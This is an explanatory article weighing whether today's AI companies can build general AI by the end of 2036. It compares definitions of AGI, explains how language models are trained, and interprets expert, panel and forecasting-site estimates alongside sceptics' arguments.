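# Can today's AI companies build general AI within ten years? The arguments and the expert estimates

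## What counts as general AI, and what the ten-year question asks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or general AI, is a hypothetical computer system that could do nearly all of people's intellectual work at least as well as they do. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes how in ten years it went from far-fetched speculation to a concrete target for many of the largest AI organisations. People disagree about whether today's companies can reach that target by the end of 2036. Some think that no company knows how to build such a system, and that both AGI and dangerous AI are unlikely in the next decade. Bouchard (2025), in *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000. Others expect it within a few years, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said in September 2026 that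 "I do think we're there". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) finds that his claim rests on no stated definition or test.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American companies, lead the field. Their strongest public models in December 2026 are Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. METR's *AGI*, a short note by a nonprofit that tests AI models, also lists Elon Musk's xAI and China's DeepSeek among the companies that intend to build AGI.

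### Four definitions

According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), the physicist Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on military technology that hardly anyone noticed, and Shane Legg, who went on to co-found DeepMind, proposed it again a few years later as a book title. The term's meaning has changed since, so people who disagree about whether general AI will exist by 2036 may have different machines in mind.

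*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked 2,778 researchers in 2023 about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports answers from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments). The panel uses its own definition. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) derives a test score from the psychology of human intelligence, while METR lists some definitions based only on economic results.

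| Definition | Standard to meet | Range of work | Limit on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (Grace and colleagues) | Better than human workers | Every task | Cheaper than human workers |
| The panel's AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | Better than the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Five times the cost of human labour |
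| AGI score of 100% (Hendrycks and colleagues) | A well-educated adult | Ten mental abilities | None |
| Economic definitions (METR) | $100 billion in profits, or 10% growth in world output | Any | None |

HLMI is the broadest definition. "Every task" includes plumbing as well as law, and the machines must work unaided. But respondents were to ignore tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. They were also to consider feasibility, not adoption, so HLMI could exist while most employers still relied on people. An older questionnaire, which *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reproduces, used the same term for a lower standard, a machine able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Grace and colleagues also asked some respondents about the "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better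 and more cheaply. The combined forecast put full automation some seventy years after HLMI, although one would expect the two to arrive at about the same time, since occupations consist of tasks. The researchers suspect that the gap is an effect of wording but could not explain it.

The panel's definition leaves out physical work and allows a system to cost more than a person, but it is otherwise strict. The system must excel in every mainly non-physical occupation, so falling short in one is enough to fail. It must also be on the market, which excludes a model that a company keeps for its own use. The forecasting question resolves when more than half of the panel's members agree that AGI exists. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* describes a set of levels that Google DeepMind has proposed. A system that beats the median skilled person is "competent" AGI, and one that beats the 90th percentile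 is "expert" AGI, which is the level the panel has chosen.

Hendrycks and colleagues start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists based on a century of statistical work identifying the test results that rise and fall together. They divide intelligence into ten abilities, each worth up to ten points. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, scored 57, while GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27. GPT-5 scored ten in mathematics and ten in reading and writing, seven in reasoning about new problems, and zero in storing long-term memories. The researchers point out that the total can mislead, because a system could score 90 with zero in long-term memory storage and still be of little use for work that builds up over weeks.

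*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the further objection that whoever runs the tests decides how to adapt them to machines, how to weight them and what memory aids to allow. These choices can change a result substantially. The AGI Society cites two scores for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of OpenAI's present model, on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can work out the goals of unfamiliar environments without instructions. The model scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next.

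The economic definitions are attractive because they require no view of intelligence. The $100 billion profit figure reportedly comes from OpenAI and Microsoft, and the 10% growth rate from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. Growth, on the other hand, could lag a capable system by years because it depends on how fast businesses adopt the technology. The profit figure also matters less than it did, because the term AGI no longer has any bearing on OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, according to Brockman as reported by Huxiu. METR reserves the term for AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert would, even on difficult projects that last for months.

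### A system that proves theorems and cannot run a shop

The definitions come apart over a system that is brilliant at mathematics and poor at business, and present models are not far from that description. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model produced the proof, and GPT-6 Astra then formalised and verified it. (The AGI Society warns against crediting one model with the abilities of another, since AGI on most definitions has to be a single system.)

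In the same year, an AI manager called Luna ran a small shop in San Francisco. Huxiu reports that the shop lost $62,000 in its first four months and fell behind on the rent, and that Luna approved staff leave indiscriminately. Luna also dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but it first needed a reminder of a policy it had written itself, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). New shops run by people often lose money too, so the overdue rent and the need for a reminder are stronger evidence of Luna's weaknesses than the loss.

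A trial with the newest models points the same way. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes how the research group Andon Labs had Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each start five businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help. All fifteen lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89 per business, but it sold nothing. This is weaker evidence, because few human founders would make a profit in three days either.

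A theorem-prover that cannot run a shop is not HLMI, because running a shop is one of the tasks HLMI must be able to do. It also fails the panel's definition if managing a shop counts as a mainly non-physical occupation. It could still score high on the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, which don't involve running a business and take off only ten points in a hundred for a complete lack of long-term memory. Proving new theorems would earn it no extra points, though, because the mathematics questions stop at calculus. If enough customers paid for its proofs and code, the system would pass the $100 billion test. On the loosest view, it became AGI years ago. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, who argues that even the first large language models were general, although they were barely articulate.

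### How companies make present models

The way companies train these models partly explains why they have progressed further in mathematics than in running a shop. A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values called weights. Training begins with text prediction. Software cuts an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each position the network computes a probability for every token that might come next. The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually follows. This is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. The training program shifts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Getting the penalty very low requires more than grammar. A network predicts the next line of a physics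 solution better if its weights capture some physics, which is why Agüera y Arcas thinks that mastery of language opens the way to much wider abilities.

After this stage, the network can continue any text but does not reliably answer questions. The company therefore trains it on example answers written by people, and then on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and a second network learns to predict their choices. The company then adjusts the model towards answers that the second network rates highly. The weakness of this method is that it rewards answers people approve of, even when those answers are wrong.

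Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces approval with an automatic check. The model attempts a problem many times, writing out its reasoning. A program checks each attempt by comparing the final number with the known answer, running the code, or submitting the proof to a proof checker. Training then makes the steps in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. Because nobody has to supply a worked solution, the model can surpass what its trainers could have written. But the method needs many tasks with quick, reliable checks, which mathematics and programming have and running a shop does not. Almost the only check on a shop is its profits, which arrive months late and depend on the neighbourhood as much as on the manager.

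Developers then turn the model into an agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps. A surrounding program gives the model a goal and a set of tools. The model writes a command, the program executes it and adds the result to the text the model works from, and this repeats. According to Faisal, the tools in the Andon Labs trial included a bank account, a debit card, a browser, email and the means to start further agents. The model's weights normally stay fixed during the task, so the agent loses anything it learns that isn't in its running text or notes. This makes it unsurprising that an agent managing a shop would lose track of its own policy.

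### Three claims that people run together

"Nobody knows how to build AGI" can mean that nobody has a theory of general intelligence, that nobody has a method known to produce it, or that nobody will produce it by 2036. People switch between these claims, though each needs its own evidence.

Researchers have no agreed theory of what general intelligence consists of, and the AGI Society notes that they have no generally accepted test for it either. Perhaps the nearest thing to a theory is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. The agent considers every computable explanation of what it has observed and gives more weight to the simpler ones. No computer can run AIXI, and it doesn't tell engineers how to build a general AI.

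The lack of a theory of intelligence does not rule out AGI by 2036. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published a theory of heat engines. Evolution produced human brains without any theory. Language models are another example. When Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig claimed in 2023 that AGI had arrived, they based this on things the models could do without direct training. These examples show only that building sometimes comes before understanding. Alchemists also lacked a sound theory, and they never made gold; physicists later worked out why no furnace could make it. The lack of a theory therefore leaves both success and failure possible, and it should equally trouble anyone who is certain that AGI is near or far off.

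METR reports that some people believe a few more years of scaling, which means training with more computing power, more data and more weights, will be enough to reach AGI, while others believe AGI needs fundamentally new approaches. Nobody has yet shown that scaling is enough, so no method is *known* to work. But a method can work before anyone knows that it does, and ten years is a long time in which to find another. A sceptic who concludes that AGI will not be built by 2036 must also argue that present methods will fall short and that nobody will find the missing piece in time. Bouchard argues that present methods will fall short because general intelligence requires quick and efficient learning, which scaling will not supply. Believers in present methods also need a further argument, since a company could have the right method and still run short of money or electricity before 2036.

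### How to read a probability by a date

Since nobody can be sure of the outcome, the claim about 2036 is best put as a probability. Forecasters usually give either the chance that AGI will exist by a certain date or a median year, the year by which they put that chance at 50%. Neither figure determines the other. Two forecasters can share a median of 2045 but disagree about 2036. One is nearly certain that AGI will come between 2042 and 2048, so she gives it almost no chance of arriving by 2036. The other has very little idea of the date and gives a 30% chance by 2036 and a 25% chance that it comes after 2100. Someone who reads only "2045" in a headline would miss this disagreement about the next ten years. If AGI did arrive in 2035, that would not prove a 20% forecast wrong, because things with a 20% chance happen one time in five.

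Published medians are also often conditional. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely most members were to agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year they would agree if they did. The experts' median answers were 80% and 2050. The chance by 2050 is therefore about 40% (0.8 × 0.5), not 50%, and the chance reaches 50% in the later 2050s. These figures are rough because the two medians may come from different people. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that scientific work would continue without major disruption, so their HLMI dates don't account for a great war or a worldwide halt to research.

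How the question is asked also affects the estimates. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the chance of HLMI within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and asked the other half how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. The average curve reached 50% after 34 years for people given fixed periods and after 17 years for people given fixed probabilities. Nobody knows which form is more accurate, and the researchers weighted them equally. A difference of several years between the medians of two surveys may therefore come only from how each asked the question.

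## What surveyed experts and forecasters estimate

Estimates of the chance of general AI by the end of 2036 range from about 10% to about 65%. The spread comes partly from real disagreement about AI and partly from differences in how general AI was defined, how questions were worded, when people answered and who chose to reply. The main surveys did not include a question about 2036, so a figure for that year has to be inferred from the dates respondents gave.

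### AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI since 2016. For the 2023 round, the organisers wrote to about 20,000 people, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. They included every researcher they could reach who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. The 2,778 who replied gave HLMI, on average, a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047 (Grace and colleagues). *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows a 20% chance by 2031 on the same curve. Linear interpolation between the 2031 and 2047 figures gives about 30% by the end of 2036.

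The forecast dates for the full automation of labour were much later, with a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. This implies a chance of slightly under 10% by the end of 2036.

These forecasts can change quickly. The researchers' 50% date for HLMI was 2061 in 2016 and 2060 in 2022. Over the next year, during which ChatGPT came out, it fell by thirteen years to 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field from April, still gives 2047 as the median of the most recent large survey, although respondents answered in October 2023, before most of the progress that people now argue about.

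AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024. The full title of *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that the expected dates had moved closer again. At least one estimate was still too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the median respondent did not expect AI to solve an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind until about 2054, about 28 years after the Navier–Stokes proof.

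### The same people, different answers

The best-known oddity in this survey is the gap of about seventy years between "every task" and "every occupation", but a smaller one is harder to explain. Respondents who were asked about HLMI, meaning AI that can do every task, gave a median chance of 10% that it would arrive within ten years. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, an overview by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports that other respondents gave a median chance of 5% that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033, which is the same ten-year period. A machine that can do every task can do an AI researcher's tasks, so HLMI cannot be more likely than AI that can do that job. Either the word "occupation" makes people think of more than a set of tasks, or many respondents answered without much thought. 80,000 Hours considers both explanations and does not choose between them.

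Whether the question fixes the probability or the period matters almost as much. A random half of the sample estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to reach a given probability, and the median answers were five years for 10% and twenty years (2043) for 50%. The other half estimated the probability of HLMI within a given period, and the median answers were 10% within ten years and 30% within twenty. Linear interpolation gives about 32% for the first half and 16% for the second by the end of 2036, so fixing the probability doubles the estimate for the ten years in dispute.

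The estimates also depend on how the answers are averaged. Grace and colleagues took the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year. If nine people say 1% and a tenth says 91%, the mean is 10% and the median is 1%. Opinions about the near future of AI are similarly lopsided. For full automation within ten years, the mean answer was 6% and the median was 0%, so at least half of those who answered this version wrote down zero. Adamczewski prefers the median, and also pools the answers about tasks with those about occupations. This gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103, using the same questionnaires that produced the widely quoted 2047 estimate. The chance by 2036 would then be well below 20%. But Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that taking the median is an improvement, and it is hard to see what could settle the question. The mean gives more weight to a confident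 minority, which is right only if that minority knows something the others don't.

The reanalysis is more useful for showing how much the researchers disagreed. A quarter of them gave automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. For HLMI within ten years, the middle 70% of answers ran from 0% to 50%. Claims that "AI researchers expect" general AI in a particular year therefore rely on an aggregate forecast that few individual researchers would share.

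Because HLMI covers physical work as well, the researchers' dates for purely intellectual work would presumably have been earlier.

### The expert panel in 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is more recent and leaves out physical work. Its experts, who answer questions every month, include computer scientists, economists and people from the technology industry, according to its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In the eighth round, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the experts gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If AGI comes, their median year for it was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047 if it comes.

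The chance by 2039 is therefore about 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20, or 20%. If that chance builds up evenly from the date of the survey, it reaches about 16% by the end of 2036, three years earlier. If the yearly chance rises over time, as the later dates suggest, the 2036 figure is slightly lower, at roughly 15%.

The product of two medians can be far from the median of the individual products, as an imaginary panel of three shows. Anna gives AGI a 95% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 60% chance of arriving by 2039, which multiply to 57%. Ben's answers of 80% and 5% give 4%, and Carla's answers of 30% and 25% give 7.5%. The median answers are 80% and 25%, and their product is 20%, but the panel's median estimate for AGI by 2039 is 7.5%. Other combinations of answers would put the true median above the product. The 15% could therefore be off by several points in either direction, even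 if every panel member behind it answered with perfect care.

It is also the chance that most of the panel will have agreed that a product already on sale is general AI, which could happen some time after general AI arrives.

Even so, the panel's 15% looks low beside the 2023 researchers' 30%, especially since the panel had seen two and a half more years of progress and its definition sets a lower bar for physical work and cost. Much of the difference probably arises because the 30% is a mean and the 15% comes from medians. Among the 2023 researchers who gave probabilities for fixed periods, the medians imply about 16%, close to the panel's figure. On this reading, the typical expert in both surveys thinks general AI by 2036 is unlikely but plausible, and a sizeable minority expects it.

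Answers to another question from the same round fit this reading. The institute asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, the experts gave a 24% chance to level 9 and an 11% chance to level 10. The superforecasters' figures were nearly the same, at 23% and 8.5%. Both groups had raised their expectations since the summer of 2025, the superforecasters by about twice as much as the experts.

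### The "rapid progress" dispute

An incorrect version of one of the panel's earlier results circulated widely. In the first round, in 2025, the institute described three scenarios for the end of 2030, with slow, moderate or rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, outperforms any human software engineer and finds new cures for cancer by itself. The institute announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress.

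But the question was what percentage of panel members would, at the end of 2030, choose each version as the best match for reality, not how likely each version was. A critical post from November 2025, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, compares this to an election, where a candidate forecast to win 55% of the vote may well have an 80% or 90% chance of winning. Two experts with very different expectations for 2030 could both answer 23% for rapid progress. One might be sure that progress will be moderate but that 23% of the panel will call it rapid anyway. The other might see a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone on the panel would call it rapid.

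One of the report's authors replied that forecasts of the panel's later votes have a practical advantage, because the institute can score them against the actual votes and so reward accuracy on a question that has no agreed factual answer. That is a fair defence of asking the question, but not of calling the answers probabilities. In early December 2025, after a writer who goes by titotal had also raised the objection, the institute made the same correction to the report and to its announcement, *Introducing LEAP* (2025). The text now states that the average expert thinks 23% of the panel will say that the state of AI most closely matches the rapid version.

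The critic's other complaint, that even the slow version was demanding, remains unresolved. That version included AI that could handle about half of all freelance programming jobs of around eight hours, and household robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes. No version described stagnation. People who see three options tend to treat the middle one as normal, so a demanding slow version may shift all the answers towards faster progress. The report's author answered that panel members who expected even slower progress could still choose the slow version as the "best match", and that some panel members thought it had already arrived. Nobody can tell how large the effect was without putting a second wording to a random half of the panel, as AI Impacts does.

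None of this affects the 80% and 2050 figures from the eighth round, because in that round the institute asked for the probability of a definite event and the answers are ordinary probabilities.

### What the AAAI respondents rejected

Sceptics often cite a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. About three quarters of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. This is the strongest survey evidence that today's methods lack something AGI requires, and the respondents know those methods well.

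This result is weak evidence about 2036, however, because the statement contains no date and concerns only one route. A researcher could agree that scaling will fail and still expect somebody to find what else is needed by 2030, or could think that scaling would work in principle but expect the money to run out first. The statement also doesn't specify how much a method can change and still count as "current". Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards was fairly new to large language models when the respondents answered, so some may have counted it as a current approach and others as a departure.

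The three-quarters figure is also a share of people, not a probability. If each of them had put the chance that scaling suffices at 30%, they would all have answered "unlikely" while still taking the possibility seriously. The survey result and the panel's 15% therefore measure different things and cannot be compared directly.

### Forecasting sites and AI safety leaders

Metaculus is a website that pools forecasts from anyone who wants to take part, and its main question on AGI has drawn nearly 2,000 forecasts. According to 80,000 Hours, the pooled forecast in February 2026 gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. A reasonable guess from those figures is 60% by the end of 2036. A straight line through them would reach almost 70%, but forecasts usually flatten after the median because the people who expect a long wait are spread over many decades. The median was fifty years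 away in 2020 and has since moved much closer, although forecasters pushed it back by two years in the year before February 2026.

The Metaculus definition is too strict in requiring general skill with robots, which a system could lack and still do all intellectual work. It is also too lenient, because it includes no requirement about long projects or new scientific ideas, so a system could meet it and still be unable to do most jobs that people do from home.

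Two older forecasts used this same definition and gave very different answers. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave a median estimate of a 25% chance by 2048. A year later Samotsvety, a team of especially successful forecasters who had followed AI closely, estimated a chance of about 28% by 2030. ChatGPT's release between the two forecasts explains some of the difference. The superforecasters also knew less about AI, and some of their predictions about computing power soon proved wrong. But people who follow AI closely tend to have already thought it important.

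That problem is most severe among people who work on preventing AI catastrophes. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in that field, polled people who were due to attend, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. The poll question described AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the kinds of job in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, whether or not employers adopted it. The median respondent put the chance of AGI at 25% by 2030 and 50% by 2033. The middle half of the 50% dates fell between 2031 and 2036, and 73% of respondents put the chance at 50% or higher by 2035. Extrapolating the forecasts to the end of 2036 gives a chance of roughly 65%. Several respondents said that including physical jobs had made their dates later, one of them by one to three years.

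This definition resembles HLMI, but it covers 90% of jobs rather than every task, and the last tenth could take a long time. Still, the fourteen-year gap between the two median dates, 2033 and 2047, is hard to explain by the last tenth alone. AI also progressed for more than two years between the surveys, and the respondents were very different people.

### Who gave the answers

The chances by 2036 in the last column are interpolations or, for the last two groups, extrapolations.

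| Group | When they answered | What has to exist | Published forecast | Chance by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2047 | About 30% |
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | Machines better and cheaper in every occupation | 50% by 2116 | Just under 10% |
| Panel experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | AGI that most of the panel recognises | 80% before 2100; if so, 50% by 2050 | About 15% |
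| Panel superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | AGI that most of the panel recognises | 80% before 2100; if so, 50% by 2047 | Similar, perhaps slightly higher |
| Metaculus users (80,000 Hours) | February 2026 | AI that passes four tests, one with robots | 50% by 2033 | About 60% |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Machines able to take over more than 90% of kinds of job | 50% by 2033 | About 65% |

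The AI Impacts survey has the best protection against selection bias. Its organisers described the topic only as the future of AI progress, paid people for their time, and compared those who replied with those who did not. About 15% of the people they contacted took part, which AI Impacts considers normal or good for a survey of this size, but the other 85% may think differently. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were somewhat less likely to reply and expected HLMI sooner, so a representative sample would have given a slightly earlier date. Only about a tenth of respondents had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, too few to have produced the result by themselves. However, AI researchers are not necessarily good forecasters, since someone can publish for years on one kind of algorithm without any special insight into where the whole field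 will be in 2036.

The panel includes superforecasters to offset this weakness, but they earned their reputation mostly on political and economic questions that resolved within a year or so. No one knows whether that skill carries over to an unprecedented event ten or twenty years away. Members must also agree to answer questions about AI every month, which probably deters people who think the subject is overblown.

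Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, and those who choose AGI seem to be unusually keen on AI. The selection was strongest among the safety leaders, because someone who thinks general AI is a century away has little reason to spend a career guarding against it, and organizers have even less reason to invite them to a summit about it. The leaders' agreement with one another is therefore weak evidence about when general AI will arrive, since their shared views help explain why they are in the group.

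Company leaders and their staff give the earliest dates. In early 2025, the heads of AI companies were talking about general AI arriving in two to five years, but their need for investors gives them an obvious incentive to say so. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Over half of these employees also think that by 2030 AI could handle four fifths or more of what they now do at work, a view that only 5% of American workers hold about their own jobs.

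Believers in fast progress are more likely to join such a company, which would produce a gap like this even if the staff had no special knowledge. But the staff also see new models first and get more out of them. In the same survey, 59% of them said that using AI cuts the time for a well-suited task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of American adults who use AI at work. Having a motive to predict fast progress also doesn't make a forecast wrong. Todd finds that over the past eighteen months, the company leaders' forecasts were only slightly too optimistic, while superforecasters and most other experts expected too little progress.

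## The view that no company knows how to build it

Surveys about the likelihood of general AI seldom record people's reasons. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a written debate with fellow researcher Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen gives unusually detailed reasons for a low estimate. Both fear that AI could kill everyone and want all work towards AGI to stop, so neither has a motive to play down the danger. They disagreed about when AGI would arrive. Demski had put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50% or 60%, and Benson-Tilsen wanted to know what Demski could have seen to justify that.

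Benson-Tilsen's *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023) defines AGI as something that changes the world in the way humanity does, by figuring out how to figure things out and then using the results to build powerful things. This definition sets a higher bar than the economic ones.

### The argument from missing ideas

Benson-Tilsen argues that general intelligence probably depends on several algorithmic ideas. People already have some, such as gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of weights used in training) and universal computation (the discovery that one machine can run any program). Computer chips don't contain such ideas by default, any more than a pile of steel is a bridge. On this view, one should expect AGI to be a fairly long way off before looking at present systems. Benson-Tilsen also claims there is no strong evidence that people have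 found all or most of the ideas. Without knowing how much is missing, one should spread the probability of AGI's arrival over many decades, with a little extra on the near future because of recent progress.

Evolution found the ideas through an enormous search. It varied many features of brains at once, and its feedback covered whole lives, so it could select for a small genetic change that affected learning even if the benefit appeared only after twenty years of experience. AI researchers get most of their feedback from short tasks and small trial runs. Benson-Tilsen still expects them to be about a million times faster than evolution, but also to produce lopsided systems that are strong wherever feedback is quick, and an AI that can prove theorems but cannot run a shop fits this expectation well.

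Most of the dispute concerns the claim about evidence, because present models do so many things that look intelligent. If a person talks fluently about category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, a listener can infer that she would recognise the same structures in a new setting and could say what happens if one of their properties changes. A language model's fluency does not support the same inference, because the model learned from text that other people wrote. Benson-Tilsen thinks that when chatbots appeared, most observers rightly concluded that machines had become surprisingly general, but failed to conclude that conversation takes less general intelligence than everyone had assumed.

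He also doubts that the missing ideas are hidden in the training text. Mathematicians publish finished proofs and leave out the false starts, and nobody could write down every half-formed idea they had along the way. Children largely form their own concept of a chair before they learn the word, whereas models mostly copy the concepts of the people who wrote the text. This argument is somewhat weaker now that models are trained by reinforcement learning on checkable problems, where they produce false starts of their own and learn from them.

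Optimists often reply that only one thing is missing, such as memory or self-play, in which a program improves by playing against copies of itself. Benson-Tilsen answers that having some version of an idea is different from having its most powerful version. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess through self-play, but children's play is much richer than a game against a copy.

Researcher Carl Shulman argues that the yearly chance of AGI is unusually high now because companies are moving so quickly through the amounts of computing power that might be enough to build it. Benson-Tilsen accepts this only if all the necessary inputs are growing, and he thinks original thought about intelligence is growing slowly. He argues that many new researchers scale up or vary existing ideas, and that some insights have to wait for earlier ones however many people are working.

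### From missing ideas to a date

In a 2023 essay, Benson-Tilsen gave AGI a 3% to 10% chance within 10 to 15 years and a further 40% to 45% over the following 45 years, with a median of about 2075. The first period ends between 2033 and 2038, so 3% to 10% is a rough estimate for 2036. He presented the figures as guesses and said the first would have been lower if he had not allowed for errors in his own reasoning. Around the end of 2024 he wrote that he still agreed with basically all of the essay. In July 2025 he put the chance that work like OpenAI's would lead to AGI by 2030 below 4%, and in the comments he gave his own probability for 2030 as about 0.5% or 1%.

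He suggests that a model of the wait could start from Erlang distributions, which describe how long a given number of events takes if they arrive one after another at a steady average rate. Suppose AGI needs *k* more insights and researchers have λ of them a year on average. The chance that all *k* arrive within *t* years is

1 − e^(−λt) × [1 + λt + (λt)²/2! + … + (λt)^(k−1)/(k−1)!]

Benson-Tilsen puts no numbers into the formula. The ones below are invented, and give the chance that the last insight arrives within ten years.

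| Insights still missing | One insight per decade | Two insights per decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 86% |
| 2 | 26% | 59% |
| 3 | 8% | 32% |
| 4 | 2% | 14% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 5% |

Someone who finds all five rows equally likely gets a 20% chance at the slower rate and 40% at the faster one. At one insight every twenty years, the same calculation gives 10%, the top of Benson-Tilsen's range. Not knowing how much is missing therefore doesn't produce a very low estimate by itself. A forecaster also has to believe that insights are rare or that at least three are missing. Benson-Tilsen does think insights are rare, but he admits he has almost no idea how much more understanding AGI requires, which is hard to reconcile with 3%.

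Yarrow Bouchard gives a still lower estimate, well under 1 in 1,000 by the end of 2032, with more than 95% confidence. Benson-Tilsen, also a sceptic, thinks the chance is obviously above 1 in 1,000 even by 2030. Part of the gap comes from Bouchard's definition, which requires AGI to be as reliable, adaptable and creative as people and to learn from as few examples, so a machine that did every job well but needed far more examples to learn would not count.

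Bouchard's main reason is that scaling will not remove these weaknesses and that nobody can predict when the research needed to remove them will succeed. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* describes two open problems, learning continuously and learning from video. *On January 1 2030 there will be no AGI* adds that most experts doubt that scaling up language models could lead to AGI, which the AAAI survey also found. It also says that some prominent optimists have been wrong before, that stock prices do not reflect an expectation of AGI within five years, and that most experts' forecasts are closer to 50 or 100 years than to 5 or 10. Those longer forecasts fit the 2023 survey's dates for the full automation of labour, but not its dates for HLMI or the expert panel's dates.

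These are good reasons for a low estimate, but not for one below 1 in 1,000. If the necessary breakthroughs "could easily take many decades", they could also take only one decade, and a forecaster would need to know a great deal about the missing ideas to rule that out.

### What Altman and Sutskever have said

In January 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on his blog that the company was "confident we know how to build AGI" as people had traditionally understood the term. He did not describe the method. He probably meant at most that OpenAI had a research plan its staff expected to work, since no one had yet carried such a plan through.

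Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, spoke of "systems that don't exist, that we don't know how to build" in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that AI had returned to an age of research. When Patel asked how a machine could learn the way a teenager learns to drive, Sutskever pointed out that a learner driver can tell how well she is doing long before the lesson ends. Patel pressed him on how to build this ability into a machine, and he replied that he had many opinions but was not free to discuss them.

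Sutskever still expected AI that learns as people do, and then surpasses them, within five to twenty years, a range of 2030 to 2045 that includes 2036. This is consistent with his admission that nobody knows the method, because a researcher can have reasons to think a problem is soluble before finding the solution. But he did not give his reasons, so outsiders have only his reputation to go on. The admission would be more trustworthy if it went wholly against his interests, but his small research company cannot outspend OpenAI and benefits if investors believe that ideas matter more than computing power.

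### Four researchers with other plans

Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton, François Chollet and Jeff Hawkins all think large language models, as the leading companies have developed them, lack something essential, but they disagree about what it is.

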